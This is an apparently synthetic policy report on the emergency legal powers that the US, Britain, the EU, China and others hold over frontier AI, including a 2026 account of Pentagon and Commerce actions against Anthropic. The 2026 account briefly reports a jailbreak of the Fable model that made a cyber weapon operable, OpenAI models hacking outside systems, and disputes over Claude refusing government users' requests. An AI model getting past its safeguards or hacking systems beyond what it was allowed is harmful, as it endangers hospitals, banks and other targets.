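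The government has used the Act on computing before. In 1978 it put a secrecy order on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and withdrew the order after he objected publicly. A new chip design or training method could be put under a secrecy order today, but only if someone applied to patent it, and frontier companies can keep their training methods as trade secrets instead. The Act also gives the government no power over a model that is already running.

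Theft of model weights is a different kind of secrecy problem. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, 30 November 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business decisions. Existing emergency law only partly supports that argument. IEEPA can block a foreign buyer, and the DPA can make a company report how it protects its weights, as Biden's 2023 order did. Neither clearly lets the president order a company to fix bad security.

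Government contracts may be more useful. Bullock and colleagues think courts would probably let the president attach AI safety conditions to federal contracts, because the conditions need only a "reasonably close nexus" to economical and efficient procurement. This requires no emergency, but a company can avoid the conditions by giving up government contracts. Ball and Frazier describe a non-coercive use of the Homeland Security Act, in which a finding that a significant cyber incident is imminent could release federal money to test and protect the networks of hospitals, local governments and others before a dangerous model comes out.

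### Controlling the electricity

A data center cannot run for long without electricity, so powers over the grid reach AI indirectly. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order power companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity during a war, a shortage or a sudden increase in demand. New data centers are one cause of rising demand. The secretary could use such an order to keep a data center running, or perhaps to send its electricity somewhere else.

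Congress added a more forceful power in 2015. If the president declares a grid security emergency over a cyberattack, a physical attack, an electromagnetic pulse or a solar storm, the energy secretary can issue orders to the owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure. A large data center could count as a user. Each order lasts up to 15 days and can be renewed, but it must be for protecting or restoring the grid. The secretary could plausibly order a data center to disconnect if it hosted a model that was attacking power stations, but the law would not apply if the model was instead helping someone make a biological weapon. Even after being disconnected, the data center might keep running for a while on backup generators.

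So far, the Trump administration has used emergency law to get AI more electricity. According to the Sheridan Express article *President Invokes Defense Production Act on Energy Infrastructure, Including Data Centers* (2026), Trump invoked the DPA on 20 April to support large energy projects, including data centers, after declaring an energy emergency in 2025.

### What the government has to pay for

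Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use. The government can use it without an emergency, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which courts usually measure by market value. A president also needs a statute that authorizes the taking. Many statutes let federal agencies take land, and the government can become the owner as soon as it files a declaration and deposits its estimate of the price. An agency could acquire a data center's site and buildings this way if Congress had given it the authority and money to do so.

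Congress would probably have to pass a new law before the government could take AI model weights by eminent domain, because weights are not land and no general statute lets an agency condemn them. A separate federal law lets the government use patented inventions and copyrighted works without permission, after which the owners can sue for payment, but it doesn't cover trade secrets.

Compensation for a model's weights would be hard to set. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property that the government must pay for if it takes it. If an agency copied the weights, it could argue that the company had lost little because it still had a working model. The company would answer that the weights were valuable because nobody else had them. Investors value the largest AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, so a court that agreed with the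 company could order the government to pay an enormous sum. But the government doesn't have to pay in advance, so the cost might not prevent a seizure during a crisis.

Shutting a business down can cost the government much less than taking it over. During the Second World War, the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed the mine owners nothing, partly because it had never taken possession of the mines. In 1951, the Court had ruled that the government did owe compensation for a coal mine it had taken over during a strike. An AI company under a temporary shutdown order would find it harder to win compensation than one whose data center the government had occupied.

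Seizure is also harder to authorize than restrictions on foreign users. IEEPA allows those restrictions once the president declares an emergency, while the laws that let the government take over a plant apply only after a company refuses an order for military goods.

| Law | Priority access | Direction of what is built | Restriction or shutdown | Seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, Title I | Strong for services already on sale | Weak for forced retraining | Possible through allocation | Weak for weights |
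| IEEPA | None | Weak | Strong for sanctioned countries, weak at home | Foreign attackers' property only |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Carrier traffic in wartime | None | Network links, in war or under threat of war | Temporary control of network links, with compensation |
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | Military orders for goods | Military goods the plant can produce | None | Plant, after a refused order |
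| Title 10 mobilization power | Military orders, in war or imminent war | Military supplies the plant can make | None | Plant, after a refused order in war or imminent war |
| Invention Secrecy Act | None | None | Disclosure of inventions in patent applications | None |
| Federal Power Act | None | None | Indirect, through electricity | None |
| Eminent domain | None | None | None | Land and buildings; weights probably need a new law |

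## What could governments outside the United States order?

Britain, the European Union and China all have ordinary statutes that let officials direct private companies in an emergency. British ministers could order almost anything for up to a month. The EU's binding emergency orders apply to chip factories. China has a broad mobilization law that its leaders have rarely needed. No legislature wrote these laws for AI models, so how they apply to AI has to be inferred from their wording.

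### Britain: almost any order, for thirty days

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the UK government make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws that skip the usual parliamentary process. It can do so when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens serious damage to national security. The Act's list of threats to human welfare includes loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of money, energy, communications, transport or health services, but not mass unemployment. An AI system's attack on hospitals or the power grid would qualify, even if the system ran on servers abroad.

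The emergency must also have happened, be under way or be "about to occur", and the need for new rules must be urgent. A warning that AI might become dangerous in a few years would probably not meet these conditions. Formally, the monarch makes the regulations, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting might cause serious damage.

The regulations can do anything an Act of Parliament could, as long as the person making them is satisfied that each measure is appropriate and proportionate. Ministers could requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation", destroy it, ban specified activities and set aside other laws. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a minister could order it to halt a training run there, or to hand over or delete any model weights it held in the country. A US president would need several statutes to do all that, and might not have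 the authority to take the weights.

The regulations can't conscript anyone, ban strikes, or amend the Human Rights Act or the emergency part of the 2004 Act. The maximum penalty for breaking the regulations is three months in prison and a fine, which would do little to deter a large company. The government could, however, confiscate a data center instead of relying on fines.

The time limits are much stricter than American ones. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse 30 days after ministers made them, though ministers can then make new ones. Parliament can also amend or cancel them at any time and, unlike Congress, doesn't face a presidential veto. But a lapse doesn't undo what officials have already done, so the Act alone wouldn't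 require an agency to delete model weights it had copied.

No government has used the emergency powers in the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and a new Coronavirus Act instead. A UK government review (2022) described the powers as a way to make temporary legislation "in the most serious of emergencies". The UK government's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Call for Views* opens the whole Act to review again.

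One reason the powers have not been used is that a British government with a majority can get a new law almost as quickly. On Saturday 12 April 2025, Parliament passed an Act in a single day that let ministers direct steel companies, so that they could keep the blast furnaces running at Chinese-owned British Steel. Ministers could ask for a similar law for AI, and like the steel Act, it could have no expiry date instead of lapsing after 30 days.

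### The European Union: orders for chips, requests for the rest

The nearest European counterpart to the American rated order is in the EU's 2023 Chips Act. This power applies only in a semiconductor crisis, meaning a shortage so severe that critical sectors can't get, repair or maintain essential products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a "crisis stage", and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, decides by qualified majority whether to activate it. The stage lasts up to 12 months, and the Council can prolong it more than once.

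During the crisis stage, the Commission can issue priority-rated orders, which a chip factory must fill ahead of all its other obligations. These bind factories that hold a special EU status and companies that agreed to such orders in return for public money. The Commission must hear from the company before issuing an order, consider its costs and set a fair price. It can't issue an order that would impose an unreasonable economic burden. A company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to 1.5 percent of its daily turnover for each working day, or about €410,000 a day for a company with €10 billion in annual sales.

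This power would do little to secure compute for AI. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), a proposal to replace the 2023 law, puts the EU's share of world chip production below 10 percent and describes the EU as almost entirely dependent on the United States and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips. The Commission can't order a European factory to prioritize chips the factory can't make. The orders also don't cover computing time in a data center, only chips and related products.

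The June 2026 proposal keeps the crisis stage and the priority-rated orders almost unchanged. Its bigger change would let the European Commission compel companies to answer its questions once it saw a risk of serious disruption. At present, it can do so only during a crisis stage. The Commission also wants a European factory for leading-edge chips, with pilot production possible between 2030 and 2033. The proposal is not yet law. According to European Parliament Research's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), it went to the Parliament's industry committee with an impact assessment that named insufficient crisis readiness as a core problem. The Council didn't activate the crisis stage even in late 2025, when a shortage of basic chips disrupted European carmakers.

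The European Union's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) applies to sudden, exceptional events that severely disrupt trade or supply chains within the EU, and its preamble gives large-scale cyberattacks as an example. The Council can switch on an emergency mode for up to six months at a time. But the Act excludes semiconductors and defense products. The Commission can send companies "priority-rated requests" only for goods, and it must tell them that they are free to refuse. A company can be fined, up to €100,000, only if it accepts a request and then fails to carry it out.

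The Act gives officials a little more power over services. The Council could list cloud computing as a "crisis-relevant service", and the Commission could then require providers to report shortages or explain why they won't. Member states also couldn't ban their companies from supplying a listed service to the rest of the EU, which might stop one country from keeping its data centers for its own use. These rules began to apply only in May 2026, so they have almost no track record.

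The EU would do better to stop a dangerous model with an ordinary regulation, the AI Act of 2024. It lets the Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. The Commission can use this power without an emergency or a six-month limit, but can't use it to make a developer provide anything.

In the European Union, the stronger powers belong to the member states, which keep sole responsibility for national security. France, home of the AI developer Mistral, revised its requisition law in 2023. The government can now requisition any person, company, goods or services needed to meet a present or foreseeable threat to activities essential to the life of the nation. It does so by decree in the Council of Ministers, without a prior vote in parliament. The wording easily covers a data center and probably covers Mistral's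 engineers.

### China: a mobilization law that the Party rarely needs

China's National Defense Mobilization Law took effect in July 2010 and applies when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened. The standing committee of the national legislature then decides on a general or partial mobilization. If the threat is direct and can't wait, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission may act before the committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. An accident at a Chinese AI company would not fit these conditions well unless a hostile power was involved, though "security" is a broad word.

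Once mobilization begins, companies with military assignments must convert or expand their production, and their suppliers must put that work first. The state can requisition equipment, premises and other property when its reserves fall short. Owners must accept, and the state must return what it took and compensate them for losses. The state can also take control of telecommunications and information networks. With some exemptions, men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe "national defense service", which includes supporting the armed forces. An official could probably use that duty to keep AI engineers at work, whereas the DPA's priority power excludes employment contracts.

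The law sets no expiry date for these measures. The authorities must lift them after the threat has passed, but the authorities also decide when that is. China has not announced a national mobilization under the law. The best-known recent requisition, in February 2020, relied on other laws. The city of Dali seized surgical masks that were on their way to Chongqing, another Chinese city. After a public outcry, Dali had to give masks back, and higher authorities punished city officials.

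The Communist Party has quicker ways to direct a company. It has committees inside most large private firms, and in some of them state investors hold small stakes that carry unusual influence. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. Regulators also summon executives for talks. In November 2020 they summoned Jack Ma and other leaders of the payments company Ant Group, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended what would have been the world's largest share offering. In 2025, according to press reports, officials told Chinese technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, although no published law banned the purchases.

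None of this requires an emergency declaration, and a company that receives its instructions in a meeting has no published order to challenge in court. Much of the evidence comes from anonymous accounts, so it is hard to know how often companies resist or stall. Technical problems can also limit what official pressure achieves. Press reports in 2025 said that officials encouraged the developer DeepSeek to train a model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips after the training runs failed.

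### What a country without a frontier company can reach

Most governments have no frontier developer to command, but many have large data centers in their territory. A requisition law like France's would let officials occupy one, use its chips or cut its power. But if the weights on the servers were encrypted and the company kept the keys in California, officials could use the chips but not the company's frontier model. They could instead run a model whose developer had published the weights, which might be good enough in many emergencies.

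Governments outside the United States can cut off local access to an AI service much more easily than they can keep it open against the developer's will, since the developer can switch the service off from abroad. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. The authority didn't need access to OpenAI's servers to do this.

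Governments can also question the many frontier researchers who work outside the United States, order them to do things or stop them from leaving. This gives a government some of what the researchers know, but not the thousands of chips or the rest of the team.

The Netherlands could restrict the supply of new advanced chips, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to print the most advanced ones. The Dutch government controls the export of these machines under ordinary trade law and has never let ASML ship one to China. In 2023 it also began to require licenses for some of the company's less advanced machines. Such controls take years to have an effect and would be nearly useless against a model that was already causing harm, because the chips already in data centers would keep running.

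### When two governments give conflicting orders

The Dutch government has also used an emergency law to control a chip company. On 30 September 2025 it invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 statute for keeping essential goods available in an emergency, for the first time. The order covered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch maker of basic chips. For up to a year, it let the economy minister block or reverse company decisions, including moves of assets or technology, while normal production continued. Within days China's commerce ministry barred exports by Nexperia's operations in China, where most of the company's chips were packaged.

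The company's Dutch and Chinese operations then split. Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff to follow local managers rather than the Dutch head office, and the head office stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory. Carmakers began to run out of parts. China started to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November, less than two months after issuing it. The European Commission now cites the case as one of the shocks that exposed Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. The Dutch order was apparently lawful and the company's headquarters obeyed it, but China controlled a production step that the factories in Europe couldn't replace.

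No international body routinely settles conflicts between the orders that different governments give a company. A state may tell its companies how to behave abroad, but it can't send officials to enforce the order in another country without that country's consent. A company usually obeys the government that can harm it more.

Under the EU's Chips Act, a chip company in the EU that receives a priority order from another country, such as a rated order under the US Defense Production Act, must tell the Commission or risk a fine of up to €150,000. If the foreign order would significantly affect critical sectors in Europe, the Commission can issue a competing order. The Act then protects the company from liability for contracts it has to break. It doesn't protect the company from prosecution in the United States, although the company could argue that this risk makes the European order an unreasonable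 burden. To prevent such conflicts, the Act also requires companies that want the special EU status to give an assurance that no foreign obligation would interfere with their duties in Europe. The 2026 proposal keeps that requirement.

Blocking laws go further and forbid companies to obey a foreign government. The EU's blocking statute covers a list of American sanctions laws, mostly on Cuba and Iran. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that the ban applies even when no American authority has ordered a company to comply with the sanctions. The court also said judges must weigh whether obeying the ban would cause the company disproportionate losses. The statute wouldn't cover an American order about AI unless the EU added the underlying law to the list. Since 2021, China's commerce ministry has also had the power to forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified.

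Suppose the US government bars foreigners from using a frontier model, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, and the British government issues emergency regulations ordering the developer to keep serving British hospitals. The developer would almost certainly cut the hospitals off and accept the British fine, because its executives, engineers and model weights are in the United States, where disobedience could lead to prison. Britain would have a better chance of keeping the hospitals' access if a copy of the model were already running in a British data center, under staff who lived in Britain and controlled access to it.

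## What has the US government already done to control AI models in the name of security?

In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, forced two of its models offline worldwide with a single letter, and began to review new models before release. Trump never declared an emergency over AI. His defense secretary threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act (DPA) but never issued an order under it.

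### The Pentagon demands "any lawful use"

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms for Pentagon users were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and fire without a human decision. For a long time the Pentagon raised no security concern about those terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

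The dispute began in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to run such weapons, since a mistake could be grave, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth made the demand official policy in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon AI contract.

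The Pentagon had a military reason to dislike Anthropic's terms. Officers who plan an operation around software need to know it will work, and they can't stop to negotiate what counts as "autonomous". The law already limits what the military may do, and the Pentagon didn't want a supplier to add limits of its own. Sharon Swingle, a Justice Department lawyer, told an appeals court in May that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto", and that its software might contain red lines the government didn't know about (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Even Endrias and Rozenshtein, in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (2026), agree that a vendor who can restrict uses during an operation creates a single point of failure.

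The government could also point to actual incidents. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also recently disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude from an ongoing military operation overseas.

Anthropic answered that it couldn't change Claude without the military's permission and didn't want to second-guess operations. The California court accepted much of this. It found that the two limits existed only in the contract and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The refusals that government lawyers repeatedly cited came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, not the version for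 national security users.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act allows this. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since Claude could hardly be both too dangerous to use and too important to do without. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access.

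### Two designations, two courts

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors, and Anthropic runs its models on their clouds. Endrias and Rozenshtein point out that if Amazon and Google had obeyed Hegseth literally, Anthropic would have lost the compute it needs to operate.

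Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving the military for up to six months, to allow a smooth transition. Hours after Trump announced the ban, US forces reportedly used Claude in strikes on Iran. The next day OpenAI announced its own contract for classified work and said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. People disagree about whether OpenAI's limits restrict the Pentagon as much as Anthropic's did, because some of OpenAI's may only restate existing law and policies that the government can change.

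Trump's post cited no statute, and Endrias and Rozenshtein could find none that supported a government-wide ban issued that way. Hegseth's designation had a firmer basis. On 4 March Anthropic received two letters, each relying on a different procurement law meant to keep compromised technology out of government systems:

- 10 U.S.C. 3252 applies to the Pentagon's national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them, and it gives the company no notice or chance to respond.
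- 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 act, lets any agency head exclude a supplier. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to disrupt its use. The company normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency head can act before that if "an urgent national security interest" requires it.

Under both laws, the secretary must find that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. The only earlier public use of such laws was a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties, and it applied only to intelligence contracts.

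Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts, and it sued in both on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the section 3252 designation and both social media directives. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes her view that the government's actions looked like "classic First Amendment retaliation". Under her questioning, the government's lawyers retreated from Hegseth's post and acknowledged that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

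On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and that its objections were substantial. But they weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with the military's choice of AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation therefore stayed in force, although another court had blocked a separate designation within the previous two weeks.

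The final rulings split the same way. On 27 August Lin decided the San Francisco case for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it distrusted Anthropic because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process, and exceeded its authority under section 3252. She also observed that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, which is odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

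On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a risk, because it couldn't be sure that Claude would perform as needed. He rejected the free speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company.

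The wording of the two statutes explains part of the split. An American company in an open contract dispute is hard to describe as "an adversary" intent on sabotage, but it easily fits "any person", and a model that declines a task might count as a manipulated product. The wording can't explain why the two courts saw the government's motive so differently, and on that question Lin's ruling seems better supported. She relied on what officials had said and done at the time, including Hegseth's attacks on Anthropic's "arrogance" and the Pentagon's continued pursuit of a contract after it had designated the company a risk. Both critics and defenders of the Pentagon accept that the department can buy from another company.

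The D.C. Circuit's reading could affect every frontier developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

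Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal her August ruling too. For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while other agencies can use Claude.

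### The letter that switched off Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June, while those cases were still in court, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a license before the company gave any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched off both models for everybody (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

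The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. The department had used these letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The letter's contents were not public until Bloomberg published it four days later.

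The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak) that made a cyber weapon operable. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said officials imposed the controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The danger he described is serious, because a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes working code to exploit them could help an attacker break into hospitals or banks before anyone had a fix.

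Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow jailbreak that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government already knew about them and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, so it was reasonable to suspect a grudge. But Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from a false alarm. If the warning did come from Amazon, it is hard to dismiss the security concern as entirely a pretext.

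The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds in the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the department require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

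Lawyers raised several objections to the letter. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter required a license for foreigners from every country. Export rules define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify that item.

The most serious objection is that using a model over the internet may not involve an export. A customer sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself said that remote access to cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

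The government has two possible answers. The first is that access to a model gives away some of the underlying technology if foreign rivals can extract the model's abilities by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But Harvard Law Review compares this with software in machine-readable form. An engineer can, with effort, partly reconstruct a program's source code from that form, yet the rules don't treat giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The second answer is that some outputs, such as working attack code, might themselves be controlled technology. That would support a ban on those outputs, but on the whole model only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop them, which the two sides disputed.

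Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote before the letter became public. The analyses by Mayer Brown and in the *Harvard Law Review* essay drew on the letter's actual grounds and were more doubtful. The government's case is strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights directly and much weaker for ordinary customers. Those employees may be among the people Anthropic would need to fix a security flaw.

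Access came back in stages. On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second one that lifted the license requirement for Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said that the government had approved the model for a set of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter didn't mention Fable 5, the more widely used model, so it stayed unavailable a little longer. Rasser says the worldwide withdrawal lasted 18 days, which would mean it ended on about 30 June.

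### How a voluntary review came to look like a license

Trump had signed an executive order on the same problem ten days before the letter to Anthropic. Anthropic had announced in April that Mythos was unusually good at hacking, and officials wanted to see such models before the public did. An early draft of the order asked companies for 90 days of access before release. Newsday reported that Trump canceled a 21 May signing ceremony because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June asks for up to 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the shorter period to industry complaints about the draft.

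Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the government builds a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then show the government such a model before giving it to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government choose together which partners get it early. This is meant to give defenders a head start. If a hospital or a community bank can use a new model to find and patch its own flaws, an attacker who gets the same model a month later will find less to exploit.

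Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. But another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the order did not prevent the Commerce Department from sending its letter to Anthropic ten days later.

OpenAI launched the next frontier model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter. It released the model to only a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch but was limiting it at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early August officials reportedly finished the framework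 that the June order had called for, but they still hadn't published it in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders couldn't tell about it, including which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these steps add up to a licensing system that Congress never authorized. The government sets the standard, decides who gets a model early and tells the company when it may release the model. A company can refuse, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner worries most about secrecy and favoritism. In one of his hypothetical cases, the president names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. In another, the president holds back one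 company's model and approves a model from a rival in which his family has invested. Conner doesn't claim that either has happened, and he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

The administration denies that it is licensing anything. The White House says companies share their models voluntarily in the June process, and at an event in September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). OpenAI explained its cooperation by calling the limited release a "short-term step" toward broader availability and saying that it was helping to develop a repeatable process for later models.

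The government required a license for Fable and Mythos, so the term "licensing" clearly fits. GPT-5.6 is a less clear case. OpenAI agreed to a request, but two weeks earlier the government had shown that it could take a competitor's best models off the market in an evening. "Licensing" fairly describes the pressure OpenAI faced, though one launch is weak evidence of a lasting system. It would be easier to judge how voluntary the process is if a company had declined to take part and released a model anyway.

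On 29 September, Trump brought technology executives to the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. It followed a series of safety failures, including hacks of outside systems by OpenAI's models. The accord commits the companies to four layers of checks, including outside reviews and independent board-level supervision. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump compared the accord to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House is considering whether to give it legal force.

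Trump also signed an executive order that day making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The order had little to do with safety.

### Control without a declared emergency

None of these steps relied on a declared national emergency, although one of the procurement laws has an urgency clause of its own.

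| Step in 2026 | Legal basis | Emergency declaration | 
|---|---|---|
| DPA threat, 24 February | DPA; no order followed | Not needed |
| Government-wide ban, 27 February | No statute cited | None |
| First designation, 3 March | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Not needed |
| Second designation, 3 March | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Not needed; an agency head can delay notice in urgent cases |
| Review order, 2 June | President's general authority | None |
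| Fable and Mythos letter, 12 June | Export Control Reform Act and regulations | Not needed |
| GPT-5.6 limited release, 26 June | Government request | None |
| Unpublished framework, August | June order | None |
| Industry accord, 29 September | Voluntary promise | None |

The urgency clause in section 4713 is a small emergency power that a single agency head can invoke without the president or Congress. The Pentagon appears to have relied on it, because the designation took effect immediately and Anthropic got its chance to respond afterward. The D.C. Circuit found this procedure fair. In the other case, Lin found no urgency that excused skipping a hearing, since the Pentagon had used Claude under the same limits for more than a year.

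After Congress let the previous export law lapse in 2001, presidents kept export controls in force under IEEPA by renewing a national emergency every year, until the 2018 Act gave the controls a permanent basis. The government could have tried to use IEEPA again in June 2026 by relying on a 2019 emergency over foreign threats to American information technology. But Harvard Law Review notes that the 2019 order targeted imports, not exports.

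Because Trump didn't declare a national emergency, the safeguards in the National Emergencies Act (NEA) never applied. He didn't have to tell Congress which emergency statute he was using or publish anything in the Federal Register. The June license requirement could have stayed in force for more than a year without a renewal notice, and Congress had no declared emergency that it could vote to end. A reform that only tightened the rules for declared emergencies would not have changed what happened to Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026.

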